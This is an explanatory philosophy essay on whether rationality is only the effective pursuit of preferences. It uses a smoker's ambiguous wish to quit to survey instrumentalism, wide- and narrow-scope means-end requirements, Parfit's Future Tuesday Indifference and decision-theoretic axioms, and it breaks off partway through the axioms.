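# Is rationality only the effective pursuit of preferences, and what if the preferences are ambiguous?

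## What the instrumental view says and how a preference can be ambiguous

Instrumental rationality is taking suitable means to one's ends. Nearly every philosopher who writes about practical rationality, meaning rationality in action and decision, counts it as part of the subject. Some hold the stronger view, called instrumentalism, that practical rationality consists of nothing else. On this view, a person is rational so long as she takes effective steps toward whatever she prefers, and her ends are never irrational in themselves. Applying instrumentalism to a person requires a fact about what she prefers, and such facts can be hard to find or may not exist.

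Take Ana, who smokes every day and says she wants to stop. Her situation is common. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues (2024) estimated from a national household survey that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022, and that 67.7% of them wanted to quit. In the past year, 53.3% of smokers had tried to quit, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded, which meant going at least six months without smoking.

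On the instrumental view, whether Ana is acting irrationally depends on what she prefers overall. If she prefers to keep smoking, buying a pack each morning is an effective way to do that, and an instrumentalist has no objection, however bad the cigarettes are for her. If she prefers to stop, the same purchase works against her preference, though an onlooker would see no difference between the two cases.

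### Ends, means and preferences

An end is whatever an agent aims to bring about, whether an action or a state of affairs. A means is anything she can do that helps to bring it about. Philosophers use the word broadly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains. A means may cause the end, form part of it (not smoking on Tuesday is part of quitting smoking), meet a precondition for it or prevent an obstacle to it. It may also only make the end more likely, as medication does for people trying to quit.

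A rational person doesn't have to take every means to her ends, or even the most efficient one. In *Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Jonathan Way describes someone travelling from London to Paris who could fly but sensibly takes a slower route to visit friends. But it would be irrational to skip a necessary means, or to take no means at all, as when someone decides to give up smoking and then does nothing about it.

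The word "decides" matters there. The traditional view is that a person's ends are the objects of her desires, but much recent work identifies them with her intentions instead. Someone who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see the last showing of a film will have to give up one of them. Wanting both is not irrational, but intending to do both would be. So Ana's smoking might show that she is irrational if she has decided to stop, but not if stopping is only one of the things she wants.

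A preference is an agent's ranking of one option over another, written $X \succ Y$ when she prefers $X$ to $Y$. She can also be indifferent, which means that she ranks the two as equal rather than having no view. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that $u(X) > u(Y)$ exactly when $X \succ Y$. Suppose Ana prefers stopping to cutting down, and cutting down to carrying on as before. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this, and so do 100, 2 and 0, because at this stage only the order matters. Economists measure the sizes of the gaps by asking about gambles between outcomes. The numbers do not measure pleasure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses, a utility function exists only if the preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if the agent ranks every pair of options or holds them equal. They are transitive if, whenever she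 ranks $X$ at least as high as $Y$ and $Y$ at least as high as $Z$, she ranks $X$ at least as high as $Z$. Real people's preferences can violate both conditions.

### Coherence and reasons

The question of whether Ana is irrational conflates two questions: whether her attitudes and actions fit together, and whether she has reason to do what she does.

Fitting together has a fairly exact definition for means and ends. A person is instrumentally incoherent when she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. Suppose Ana intends to stop smoking, believes that she will succeed only if she resolves today to keep away from the smokers at work, and makes no such resolution. She can become coherent by making the resolution, giving up the plan to stop, or changing her mind about what stopping requires. Dropping the plan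 and smoking contentedly would restore her coherence as well as quitting would.

If intending an end were enough to make it true that one ought to take the necessary means, then a student who intends to pass, and believes that only cheating will do it, ought to cheat. To avoid this result, several philosophers state the requirement as a ban on intending an end and believing that a means is necessary for it while not intending that means. The student can then comply by giving up the intention to pass, giving up the belief that only cheating will work, or intending to cheat. This may look too lenient, and Way reports that some philosophers object to treating the three responses as equally good.

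Because of the word "now" in the definition, many smokers also don't count as incoherent. A first-year doctoral student who intends to graduate need not yet intend to hand in the final paperwork. Similarly, if Ana intends to stop next spring, she may be coherent this morning. Many smokers seem to be in that position. In a 2021 survey of smokers in Spain, analysed in *Factors and reasons for planning to quit smoking*, 45.6% said that they intended to quit, but only 13.0% intended to do so within six months.

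Having a reason to act is different from acting coherently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose strongest desire is for health but who, out of habit, forms the intention to smoke and lights up as the necessary means. Lighting up coheres with his intention but conflicts with his desires taken as a whole. In another case, a woman wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin. Pouring it into her tonic fits her desires and beliefs, but on a theory that looks to her actual circumstances, she has no reason to do it. In a third case, a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button to press. Pressing it would be coherent, and a philosopher who ties reasons to the agent's desires must accept that he has a reason to do it, while one who ties reasons to what is independently valuable can deny this.

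"Instrumentalism" can therefore refer to two claims, which Way separates. He uses the name only for the claim that the principles of taking means to ends are the only principles of practical rationality. He uses "the desire-based view" for the claim that what a person has reason to do depends on her desires. Both claims descend from David Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, but neither entails the other. Someone with a desire-based view can say, for instance, that wanting a thing for its own sake gives a person a reason to pursue it, which is a principle about ends. It is also not obvious that all incoherence in action is of the means-end kind, since a person who refuses to intend what she believes she ought to do also seems incoherent.

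### Three meanings of "preference"

People who agreed to judge Ana only by her own preferences could still disagree about her, because "preference" has several meanings. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, lists four everyday ones: what a person enjoys more, what she judges better, whom a policy favours, and what she chooses. The dispute about rationality mostly involves preference as choice, preference as judgment, and a broader idea of preference as a mental attitude behind choice.

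If a preference is a disposition to choose, Ana prefers smoking. She knows each morning that she could walk past the shop, and she goes in. Her remarks about stopping are at most more behaviour to consider alongside her purchases. On this reading she is not irrational, and no single choice could be, since the choice shows the preference. Only a pattern of choices could be irrational, by failing to fit any one ranking. This reading also makes it harder to explain choices by preferences. Christoph Fehige, in the Encyclopedia of Social Theory's *Preferences* (2006), asks how a tendency to do something could explain one's doing it.

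If a preference is a mental attitude, such as a stronger desire that helps cause action, Ana's purchases are evidence of what she prefers but don't settle it. She may have a stronger desire to stop smoking but buy another pack because she wrongly believes she is bound to fail and wants to spare herself pointless misery. In that case her mistake is about the facts. If she has no such belief, she looks irrational. Fehige mentions a variant on which a preference is a disposition to feel. On this variant, if Ana would be relieved to hear that she had smoked her last cigarette, that suggests she prefers to stop, but her craving at eight in the morning is also a feeling, and it suggests she prefers to smoke.

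If a preference is a judgement of what is better, and Ana is sincere, then she prefers to stop and acts against her preference every day. An instrumentalist can most easily call her irrational on this reading, but it depends on whether her judgement is partial or total. "I want to stop" might mean that stopping would be better for her health, or that it would be better all things considered, including the pleasure of smoking and the misery of withdrawal. Hausman argues that preferences in economics are mostly total judgements, and holds that these determine choice unless the person makes a mistake in carrying out the choice. It seems unlikely that Ana has made the same mistake every morning for twenty years. On his account, it may be more natural to conclude that she ranks smoking above stopping overall, and that she expresses only a partial judgement when she says she wants to stop.

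In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner replies to Hausman that economists can do without a definition of preference. Guala, in *Preferences*, describes preferences as dispositions that depend on belief and can have quite different underlying causes, which makes them neither plain behaviour nor states of mind. These views may be enough for predicting how many packs Ana will buy, but they don't help settle whether she is irrational, because the choice of definition can reverse the answer.

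### Five ways for a preference to be ambiguous

Settling on one meaning does not remove the difficulty. There are at least five ways in which what Ana prefers can still be unclear:

- The preference exists but the evidence does not fix it. Ana has a definite ranking, and the shopkeeper who sells her a pack every morning cannot tell what it is.
- It is incomplete. Ana ranks neither a long life without cigarettes nor a shorter one with them above the other, and does not hold them equal.
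- The question constructs it. Ana prefers to stop when her doctor asks about her lungs and to smoke when a friend asks about the cigarette after dinner, and she had no ranking before either of them spoke.
- It conflicts with another preference of hers. Ana prefers smoking to not smoking, and would prefer not to have that preference.
- It changes over time. Every night Ana prefers to stop the next day, and every morning she prefers to smoke.

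Economists who study smoking have found that the same behaviour can fit different preferences. Their standard model of "rational addiction" treats the smoker as someone with stable preferences who takes the future consequences of each cigarette into account. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2000) tested whether smokers look ahead, using monthly consumption figures and American state cigarette taxes that legislatures had passed but that had not yet taken effect. It found that they do. But the paper also showed that the model predicts the same forward-looking behaviour when the smoker's preferences are inconsistent over time. The two versions have very different implications for policy. With inconsistent preferences, the smoker harms herself in ways that a government should count, and the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher.

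A smoker with consistent preferences multiplies a consequence $t$ months away by $\delta^t$, where $\delta$ is a number a little below 1. In a common model of inconsistent preferences, the smoker multiplies it by $\beta\delta^t$, where $\beta$ is also below 1, so everything later is discounted further relative to today. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2020) explain in *Rational Addiction and Time Consistency* that the demand equation economists usually estimate cannot separate the short-run discount from the long-run one. More data of the same sort would not make the two smokers easier to tell apart, so they propose a more general equation.

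When a preference is incomplete, there may be no ranking to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such gaps by whether and how reflection could fill them. Sometimes a person just hasn't thought about the question, and reflection would lead to exactly one ranking, so the preference is really a hidden one. Sometimes reflection could lead to any of several rankings. And sometimes no ranking is available, as perhaps when someone has to say whether losing the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. In the second case, how a doctor or pollster asks the question may determine which ranking the person reaches, and the preference is then constructed. Robert Nozick thought constructing preferences was normal. On his account, reasons don't come with fixed weights, and a person assigns the weights while deciding.

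The classic case of conflict within one person is Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict of 1971, who takes the drug but wishes that the desire for it did not move him. Frankfurt writes, as quoted in teaching notes from Pomona College, that such a man can say he is moved by "a force other than his own". *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality (2011)* argues that preferences about preferences matter only for actions that change or maintain one's preferences, and have no bearing on actions aimed at ordinary ends. It therefore rejects the view that the higher preference is the real one and should win. On this account, Ana's wish not to want cigarettes gives her no reason to avoid lighting one, but it does give her a reason to join a programme that would dull the craving. Conflicting ordinary preferences, such as those for pleasure and for health, are no easier to combine. Ian Steedman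 and Ulrich Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for combining a person's partial rankings into a complete and transitive overall ranking can meet four plausible conditions at once.

Preferences that change over time can be hard to distinguish from preferences that conflict. Many people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, yet would rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. When day 50 comes, they may well want the single apple. Ana's nightly resolutions and the inconsistent smoker in the tax model follow the same pattern. Some apparent changes are probably not changes in preference. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that shifts in prices, income and information could explain much of what looks like changing taste, including addiction.

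Some of these ambiguities threaten instrumentalism more than others. When a preference is merely hidden, an observer can't tell what Ana wants, but she may still be acting rationally or irrationally by her own standard. The other four raise doubts about what that standard is. A defender can answer some of them by stipulation. The desire-based theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to an agent's "strongest, present intrinsic desires taken as a whole". "Present" deals with change by excluding past and future desires, and "taken as a whole" assumes that conflicting desires can be combined. Both stipulations need a defence, and neither supplies a ranking where the person has none.

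### What kind of evidence bears on what

Whether an end can be irrational in itself is a matter for philosophical argument, since two people could agree on every fact about Ana and still disagree about it. Axioms and theorems show what conditions preferences must meet for a utility function to represent them. Proofs about inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning method of inferring goals from behaviour, bear on how much of Ana's ranking the shopkeeper could recover even if he watched her forever. Choice data test whether real people choose consistently enough for a single ranking to account for their choices, though, as the cigarette taxes show, two quite different smokers can pass the same test. Experiments are better for studying constructed preferences, because an experimenter can put the same choice to similar people in two wordings and see whether their answers change. Unlike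 anyone studying Ana, a researcher who builds a simulated agent knows its goal and can check whether an algorithm that watches the agent infers that goal correctly.

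## Philosophical arguments over whether reason judges only means

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. He said the same of choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, and of preferring what one admits is one's lesser good. If he was right, a smoker could agree that cigarettes are bad for her, prefer them anyway, and be no less rational for it.

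Hume argued that reason discovers truth and falsehood. A belief can be true or false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a desire doesn't represent anything, so it can't be false and reason can't correct it. If someone wants something only because of a mistaken belief, then strictly speaking only the belief is unreasonable.

This argument proves more than most of Hume's followers want. Intentions and actions don't represent anything either, so by the same reasoning nobody could be irrational for ignoring the means to her ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers now read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason altogether. An example of John Broome's makes that scepticism hard to accept. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the window is the only way out, but he sits on the sill singing until the fire kills him.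 He has no false beliefs, yet he is plainly irrational. Conversely, a driver who stays on the wrong road because he thinks it leads to Memphis has a false belief but isn't irrational, since his intentions fit his beliefs. So a modern instrumentalist who shares Hume's view of ends needs a different argument for it.

Immanuel Kant thought that reason judges ends as well as means. In the *Groundwork* (1785), he distinguished two kinds of command. A hypothetical imperative requires a person to take the means to an end she wills. If she intends to go to law school, for example, she must sit the entrance test, but the command lapses if she gives up that end. A categorical imperative, such as a command to help someone who is drowning nearby, applies to her whatever her ends are, and Kant held that it also gives her a reason to obey whatever they are. Philippa Foot later pointed out that the second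 claim doesn't follow from the first. A club's rules apply to a member who doesn't care about them, but he may have no reason to obey them.

Kant thought that hypothetical imperatives needed no special discussion, because whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means, so far as reason governs her. Instrumentalists could welcome this, because if everyone accepts the rule about means, the burden of proof seems to fall on those who want to add rules about ends. Much of the recent debate is about whether the rule about means is as secure on its own as Kant's remark suggests.

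### Three readings of "all practical rationality is instrumental"

The slogan can be a claim about incoherence, about reasons or about deliberation.

As a claim about incoherence, instrumentalism holds that a person's intentions can clash with her other attitudes only when she neglects a means to one of her ends. One apparent counterexample is intending two things that one believes can't both be done, such as finishing a paper tonight and seeing the last showing of a film. An instrumentalist could answer that skipping the film is a necessary means to finishing the paper, so this clash also involves neglecting a means. Weakness of will is harder to explain this way. If Ana believes that she ought to stop smoking but never forms the intention to stop, she seems to be at odds with herself, yet she hasn't neglected a means to an end, because she hasn't adopted the end.

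As a claim about reasons, the slogan has a strong and a weaker version. The strong version is that the only truth about reasons is that a reason for an end gives someone a reason for the means to it. But then there would be no reasons at all, since nothing would give anyone a reason for an end in the first place. The weaker version is that any reason to do something is that doing it would help bring about a state of affairs that is desired or valuable. Desire-based theorists accept this. Value-based theorists, who think that reasons depend on what is independently worthwhile, disagree among themselves. Some accept it, while others reject it because some actions honour a thing of value without promoting it, as perhaps when someone keeps a promise to a friend who has died.

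It is hard even to state correctly how reasons for an end give reasons for the means. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a Professor Procrastinate who ought to review a book. Accepting the commission is a necessary means to reviewing it. But if he accepts, he will very probably never write the review, so it is doubtful that he ought to accept. Ana might likewise wonder whether she ought to pay for a course that she expects to abandon after a week.

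As a claim about deliberation, the slogan means that people can reason about how to get what they want but not about what to want. Desire-based theorists seem committed to something close to this, since they think a person learns which ultimate ends she has reason to pursue by finding out what she desires. A value-based theorist thinks that Ana can also ask whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the years of life she may lose, and that she can get the answer wrong. The difference matters when preferences are ambiguous. If deliberating about ends is only a way of finding out what one wants, a person with no settled ranking has nothing to find. On the value-based view, she can still think about which ends are worth pursuing.

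### The means-end requirement and its scope

Philosophers mostly agree that a person is incoherent if she intends an end but doesn't intend the means that she believes she must now intend to achieve it. The belief has to be about *intending* the means. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth needs to intend to use her instruments, but she need not intend the pain, even if she believes it is unavoidable, because it will come whether she intends it or not.

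There is less agreement about what rationality requires of someone in this position. Write $I(E)$ for intending the end $E$, $I(M)$ for intending the means $M$, $B$ for the belief that one will do $E$ only if one now intends to do $M$, and $R$ for "rationality requires that". The narrow-scope requirement is

$$\text{if } I(E) \text{ and } B, \text{ then } R\big(I(M)\big),$$

and the wide-scope requirement is

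$$R\big(\text{not } I(E), \text{ or not } B, \text{ or } I(M)\big).$$

Under the narrow-scope requirement, a ruler who intends to stay in power, and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival, must intend to kill him. If people ought to do whatever rationality requires, then he ought to intend a murder just because he plans to stay in power. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The wide-scope requirement avoids it because the ruler can comply by giving up his intention to stay in power.

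Raz (2005) argues in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that widening the scope doesn't get rid of the problem. Suppose a person has a reason to either drop the end or take the means. Taking the means is one way of conforming to that reason, so she has a reason to take them. Other considerations may outweigh this reason, but deciding to kill someone shouldn't give a would-be poisoner even a weak reason to buy poison.

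Raz's argument has a drawback, part of which he acknowledges in a footnote. A reason to post a letter seems to be a reason to post it or burn it, and burning it is one way of doing that. If Raz's step were sound in every such case, anyone with a reason to post a letter would have a reason to burn it. To avoid this, he has to deny that a reason to do one thing is automatically a reason to do either that thing or some other. He finds that rule unintuitive anyway, but a defender of wide scope could keep it and reject Raz's step instead.

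### Whether anyone has reason to comply

Everyone in this debate agrees that the man on the windowsill is irrational, but several of the people who have studied the requirement most closely doubt that there is any reason to comply with it as such.

Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, argues that there are no reasons to comply with rational requirements in general. He thinks some of these requirements have narrow scope, so reasons to comply would bring bootstrapping back. He also finds it unclear what the reasons could be. He therefore needs to explain why people feel pressure when someone points out that they are being irrational, and he argues that the pressure comes from their own beliefs about what they have reason to do. If Ana intends to stop smoking and takes no steps, a friend who calls her irrational is reminding her of reasons she already thinks she has. If she were wrong about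 having those reasons, she would still feel the pressure but would have no reason to give in to it.

One objection to this account concerns a woman who intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up the plan. Instead she forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for the killing. This goes against both her reasons and her own view of them. Yet she seems to have satisfied some requirement she was violating before, and beliefs about reasons can't explain which one.

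Broome (2005), in *Does rationality give us reasons?*, reaches a similarly negative view, although he is a leading defender of wide scope. He thinks people probably ought to have the faculty of rationality because it is useful, but it doesn't follow that they have a reason to do each particular thing rationality requires, and he finds no grounds for saying that they do.

Raz thinks the fault lies in how the person functions. He imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but has no intention of making one. Her capacity to act on what she takes to be reasons has failed, which is a defect in her as an agent even if the car is a bad buy and she is better off without it. For him, reasons to take means are a separate matter and don't depend on anyone's ends. A mother who cares only about her career has a reason to feed her two-year-old,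 and so a reason to buy food, even though feeding the child isn't one of her ends.

Raz goes further and denies that instrumental rationality is a distinct form of rationality. Suppose a teacher cares about teaching well and knows that commenting on his students' essays is essential to it, but fails to comment out of weakness of will. Another teacher believes he ought to care about teaching but, out of the same weakness, doesn't. The first fails over a means and the second over an end, but Raz thinks they violate the same standard. If he is right, instrumentalists have mistaken one way of being irrational for the only way. His argument openly assumes that there are reasons for adopting ends. An instrumentalist who rejects this assumption could still call the second teacher incoherent, but would deny that the teacher has any reason to care beyond what he already wants.

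Other philosophers have tried to say more exactly what is wrong with the incoherent combination. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, traces the fault to inconsistent beliefs. The incoherent person believes that she can achieve the end, that she can achieve it only if she intends the means, and that she doesn't intend the means. Brunero (2005), in *Two Approaches to Instrumental Rationality and Belief Consistency*, replies with the case of Alice, who intends to pass a test and knows that she has to study for it, but forgets to form the intention to study. Since she hasn't noticed this, she doesn't believe that she lacks the intention, so her beliefs are consistent even though her plan is missing a step she knows is necessary.

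Brunero prefers Broome's approach, on which the requirement applies directly to intentions, but he doubts that fitting intentions are enough. A man might intend to buy a boat and, out of weakness, also intend to borrow the money he needs for it, while seeing no reason to borrow. If he never notices that this counts against buying the boat, his intentions fit together but he has reasoned badly about means and ends. Brunero later suggested that the incoherent combination is defective because it can't fully succeed. Suppose Ana is right that she will stop only if she now intends to avoid the smokers at work. If she doesn't intend to, she won't stop. This account seems promising, and it doesn't imply that the ruler has any reason to kill his rival. It also leaves open whether Ana has a reason to repair the defect.

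### Whether a rule about means can stand alone

If the rule about means has uncertain authority, that is awkward for anyone who thinks it is the only rule. Korsgaard (1997) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that practical reason can't require people to take means unless it also requires them to have certain ends. Robert Nozick and Jean Hampton likewise argued that instrumental rationality can't be the only kind.

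Suppose throwing away her lighter would help Ana stop smoking. This gives her no reason to throw it away if she has no reason to stop. An instrumentalist will probably say that she has a reason to stop because she wants to. But this relies on a further principle, that people have reason to pursue what they want, which isn't about means. That principle applies to everyone regardless of their desires, so an instrumentalist who accepts it can't object to principles of morality or prudence merely because they would also apply in this way. Hampton added that the "ought" in a hypothetical imperative needs explaining just as much as the one in a moral command, and is no easier to fit into a scientific picture of the world.

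Korsgaard also argues that the instrumentalist can't avoid the problem by defining a person's ends by her conduct. If Ana's end is whatever she pursues, she can never fail to pursue it, and a rule that nobody can break can't guide anyone. So the instrumentalist has to distinguish her ends from what she pursues. He might say her ends are what she has reason to want, which amounts to judging ends. Or he might say they are what she "really wants", but then he needs a principle that people ought to do what they really want even when tempted to do something else, and Korsgaard thinks this too goes beyond instrumental rationality.

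Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, gives the fullest instrumentalist reply. He agrees that ends can't simply be whatever a person does. An instrumentalist who defined them that way would be like the king in *The Little Prince*, who is never disobeyed because he commands only what will happen anyway. Asked to order a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises one for about twenty to eight. Hubin also imagines a spa where Arnold pays a dollar to enter the jacuzzi, another for the sauna, another for the pool and a fourth to get back into the jacuzzi. Judged by behaviour alone, he is no different from someone who trades in a circle and ends up poorer with nothing to show for it. We excuse Arnold because we can see what he enjoys about the changes. If preferences were nothing more than choices, the circular trader would have the same excuse, and nobody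 could ever be inconsistent. (Broome has argued along similar lines that no pattern of preferences is irrational without limits on which differences a person may care about.)

Hubin thinks that an instrumentalist can easily separate ends from pursuits without judging ends. For example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother, and she pursues harmony because she believes it will lead to one. But her mother will change only if Amelia stands up to her, so given what Amelia values for its own sake, she should stop pursuing harmony. Instrumental reasons can also count against having an ultimate end. If a healthy relationship is hopeless, and wanting it keeps taking effort she needs for her other ends, she has an instrumental reason to try to stop wanting it. An instrumentalist still can't find an ultimate end irrational in itself.

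That leaves the question of where reasons come from. Hubin sets it out as three claims that an instrumentalist might be tempted to make together:

- Practical reason endorses things only as instruments to an agent's ends.
- Ends can't convey reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
- Ends are beyond rational evaluation in themselves.

These claims imply that practical reason endorses nothing. Hubin rejects the second claim with an analogy to law. On the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account, a statute is valid because it satisfies the basic rule that a society uses to recognise its laws. The basic rule is neither valid nor invalid, and people simply accept it. In Hart's comparison, it makes no sense to ask whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long, since the bar is the test of every other measurement in metres. Hubin thinks ultimate ends work the same way. What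 Ana values for its own sake is a brute fact about her psychology. For an action to be rationally advisable for her is just for it to be suitably related to that fact, which needs no rational standing of its own.

This reply is consistent, but it makes instrumentalism a more modest view than it first seemed. Hubin accepts that calling an action rationally advisable does not amount to recommending it. He would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in his sense. Korsgaard was asking what gives the rule about means its authority over the person subject to it. Hubin describes how actions look from the standpoint of that person's own values and denies that an instrumentalist owes anything more. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay defends desire-based views differently, by denying that there is a separate norm about means for critics to exploit. He argues that a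 genuine norm must be one that people can reasonably be expected to follow but could violate, and that no version of the instrumental norm meets both conditions.

Korsgaard's own account also faces two objections. She holds that to will an end is to commit oneself to the means, and that a person always derailed by timidity, idleness or depression would have no will of her own. But people can intend ends they see nothing good in. And failing once to take a necessary means doesn't put a person in danger of losing her will, so it is unclear what is wrong with a single lapse.

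A bolder defence starts from a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles gives the Tortoise two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, and concludes that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise grants both premises and asks why he must accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise grants this too, and asks again. Adding more premises will never help, because the Tortoise won't apply the rule of inference that leads from premises to conclusion.

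Someone might have ends, know the necessary means and ignore them. Persuading her to adopt the end of being instrumentally rational would be useless, because she would ignore the means to that end too. James Dreier concluded in 2001 that a person must accept instrumental rationality to be open to any reasons, and that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones.

The first of these conclusions is plausible, but the second doesn't follow from it. The Tortoise needs a disposition to draw inferences before anyone can argue him into a belief, but that doesn't mean all his reasons for belief come from that disposition. As Troy Jollimore pointed out in 2005, the available evidence may give him reason to believe something whether or not he draws the inference. Similarly, a person who can't connect means with ends may be unable to act on any reason, but this doesn't show that all her reasons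 come from her desires. The regress also seems to prove little about ends, since Korsgaard uses the same puzzle for a quite different purpose, to attack the idea that requirements of reason are facts that people discover and then apply.

### The man who ignores Tuesdays

The critics so far have argued about means. A more direct argument against instrumentalism describes an end that seems irrational in itself. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and persons*, imagined a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences, except those that fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, but beforehand he would choose agony on that day over mild pain on the Monday or Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be his and that he will hate it, so his preference doesn't rest on a factual mistake.

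Parfit thinks this preference is clearly irrational. But the man is taking an effective means to what he prefers, so an instrumentalist seems to have no grounds to criticize him. In an interview, Parfit (1995) compared this invented attitude with a common one, the tendency to care more about the near future. People put off an ordeal even when they know that the delay will make it worse. Parfit says that postponing the ordeal won't make it any less painful at the time or any less theirs. If the comparison is fair, Ana may be making a similar mistake each time she postpones the misery of withdrawal. But an instrumentalist could use the same comparison to defend the man. If wanting pleasures sooner and pains later isn't irrational, it is harder to say why indifference to Tuesdays is.

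One way to answer Parfit is to look for incoherence in the man's attitudes over time. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to the philosopher Sharon Street, considers a reading on which his preferences change at midnight and he regrets having scheduled an operation for Tuesday. His earlier and later selves would in effect be in conflict, with the earlier ones arranging for the Tuesday self to suffer. But conflict between a person's preferences on different days isn't obviously a failure of rationality on any one of them. On Monday he arranges what he wants on Monday, so an instrumentalist who counts only present desires can't object. If his indifference instead lasted through Tuesday, it would be doubtful that he was in agony, since minding a sensation seems to be part of what makes it agony.

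Another reply is to count only informed desires, the ones a person would have if she knew the facts. This works well for desires that depend on ignorance. The woman who mistakes petrol for gin wants to drink what is in her glass only because she thinks it is gin. She would lose the desire if she knew the truth, so on this view she has no reason to drink. Similarly, if Ana smokes only because she underestimates the danger, she has reason to stop. But the reply doesn't help with the man who ignores Tuesdays, because he isn't ignorant of anything.

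A theorist could go further and count only *considered* desires, those that would survive calm reflection as well as full information. The man might drop his indifference once he noticed how arbitrary it was. But if he reflects for a long time and keeps it, the theorist must either accept the desire or say that proper reflection would have removed it, and the second answer seems to be a judgement about ends. This is Korsgaard's dilemma about real and rational desires again. Idealising desires can also make them more ambiguous. Ana might come to prefer stopping if she visited a cancer ward before learning how bad withdrawal is, and prefer smoking if she did the two in the opposite order. Economists who try to remove errors from people's preferences run into related problems.

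The remaining option is to accept the verdict. On Hubin's account, choosing the Tuesday agony is rationally advisable for the man because his own values recommend it. Hubin can still think the choice terrible and try to talk him out of it, but he denies that this criticism is about rationality. This seems acceptable for an imaginary character, but less so for someone who has stopped caring about her future because she is depressed. Many people would want to say that she has reason to look after herself even if none of her desires supports it.

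### Actions over time in place of preferences

Much of this debate assumes that a person's actions have to serve the desires she has at a given moment. Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, starts from something narrower, a ranking of options from which a rational choice follows. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum argues in *Rational Powers in Action II* that this is the wrong place to begin. He returns to an older idea, which he finds in Kant, that instrumental rationality connects one thing a person is doing with another, as when she is making batter in order to make a cake. Both are actions that take time, not comparisons between options.

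Tenenbaum gives the example of riding the subway to work and spacing out until his stop. At each moment he could have graded a paper, read a book, played a game on his phone or moved to a slightly better seat. If being rational means choosing the best option at every moment, he risked falling short the whole way, as almost everybody does almost all the time. Tenenbaum thinks the trip was perfectly rational, because he was riding the subway to get to work and he got there.

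Tenenbaum also thinks that ordinary ends are too indeterminate to produce a ranking. His own ends include reading novels and doing his job, but neither settles whether a life with 3,182 novels and barely adequate work is better than one with 3,181 novels and slightly better work. On his view, a theory of instrumental rationality should explain how people can efficiently and coherently pursue what they care about, without prescribing what they should care about. He thinks decision theorists break this rule by demanding comparisons that people's ends don't supply. He knows that some versions of decision theory allow for gaps in a person's preferences, but he thinks these still start from the wrong attitude.

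Tenenbaum's view is an alternative for someone who wants to keep instrumentalism but doubts that people have complete rankings. He holds that whether a person was rational at each moment doesn't settle whether she was rational over a long period. Suppose that Ana is trying to stop smoking this year. No single cigarette need defeat the attempt, so she might smoke each one without being irrational and still, by December, have pursued her end irrationally. To judge her rationality, an observer would have to look at the whole year and know that she was trying to stop, not just wishing to.

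The approach gives less guidance when ends compete. If Ana is trying to stop smoking and to keep her friends, who all smoke, there may be many acceptable ways of combining the two, and Tenenbaum's principle won't rank them. He would probably regard that as a merit, but someone who had to advise Ana or choose for her might want more guidance.

Philosophical argument can rule out some forms of instrumentalism. A rule that only transfers reasons from ends to means can't be the source of all reasons, and an instrumentalist who equates preferences with behaviour can't call anyone irrational. Argument is much less likely to settle whether ends can be irrational in themselves. Hubin says that demanding that a theory of rationality find fault with ultimate ends begs the question, while Parfit treats the man who ignores Tuesdays as evidence that an adequate theory must do so. Another example seems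 unlikely to change either philosopher's mind. Even a philosopher who was certain that Ana's ends were beyond criticism would still have to find out whether stopping was one of them.

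## Decision theory's axioms, and choice when preferences are incomplete or cyclic

An instrumentalist who never criticizes any individual preference can still object to a combination of them. Suppose Ana preferred stopping to cutting down, cutting down to carrying on as before, and carrying on to stopping. Whatever she did, she would prefer another option, so no plan could satisfy her. Decision theory makes such objections precise with a short list of conditions on preferences, called axioms. The best-known list comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 under what conditions a single set of numbers can represent a person's preferences between gambles.

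### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

The theorem is about lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a known probability. Write $\{pA, (1-p)B\}$ for a lottery that yields $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise, where $A$ and $B$ can be outcomes or further lotteries. $X \succeq Y$ means that the agent ranks $X$ at least as high as $Y$, and $X \sim Y$ means that she is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives four axioms. The first two are the conditions that any utility function requires, now applied to lotteries:

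- Completeness: for all $A$ and $B$, either $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$.
- Transitivity: if $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$.
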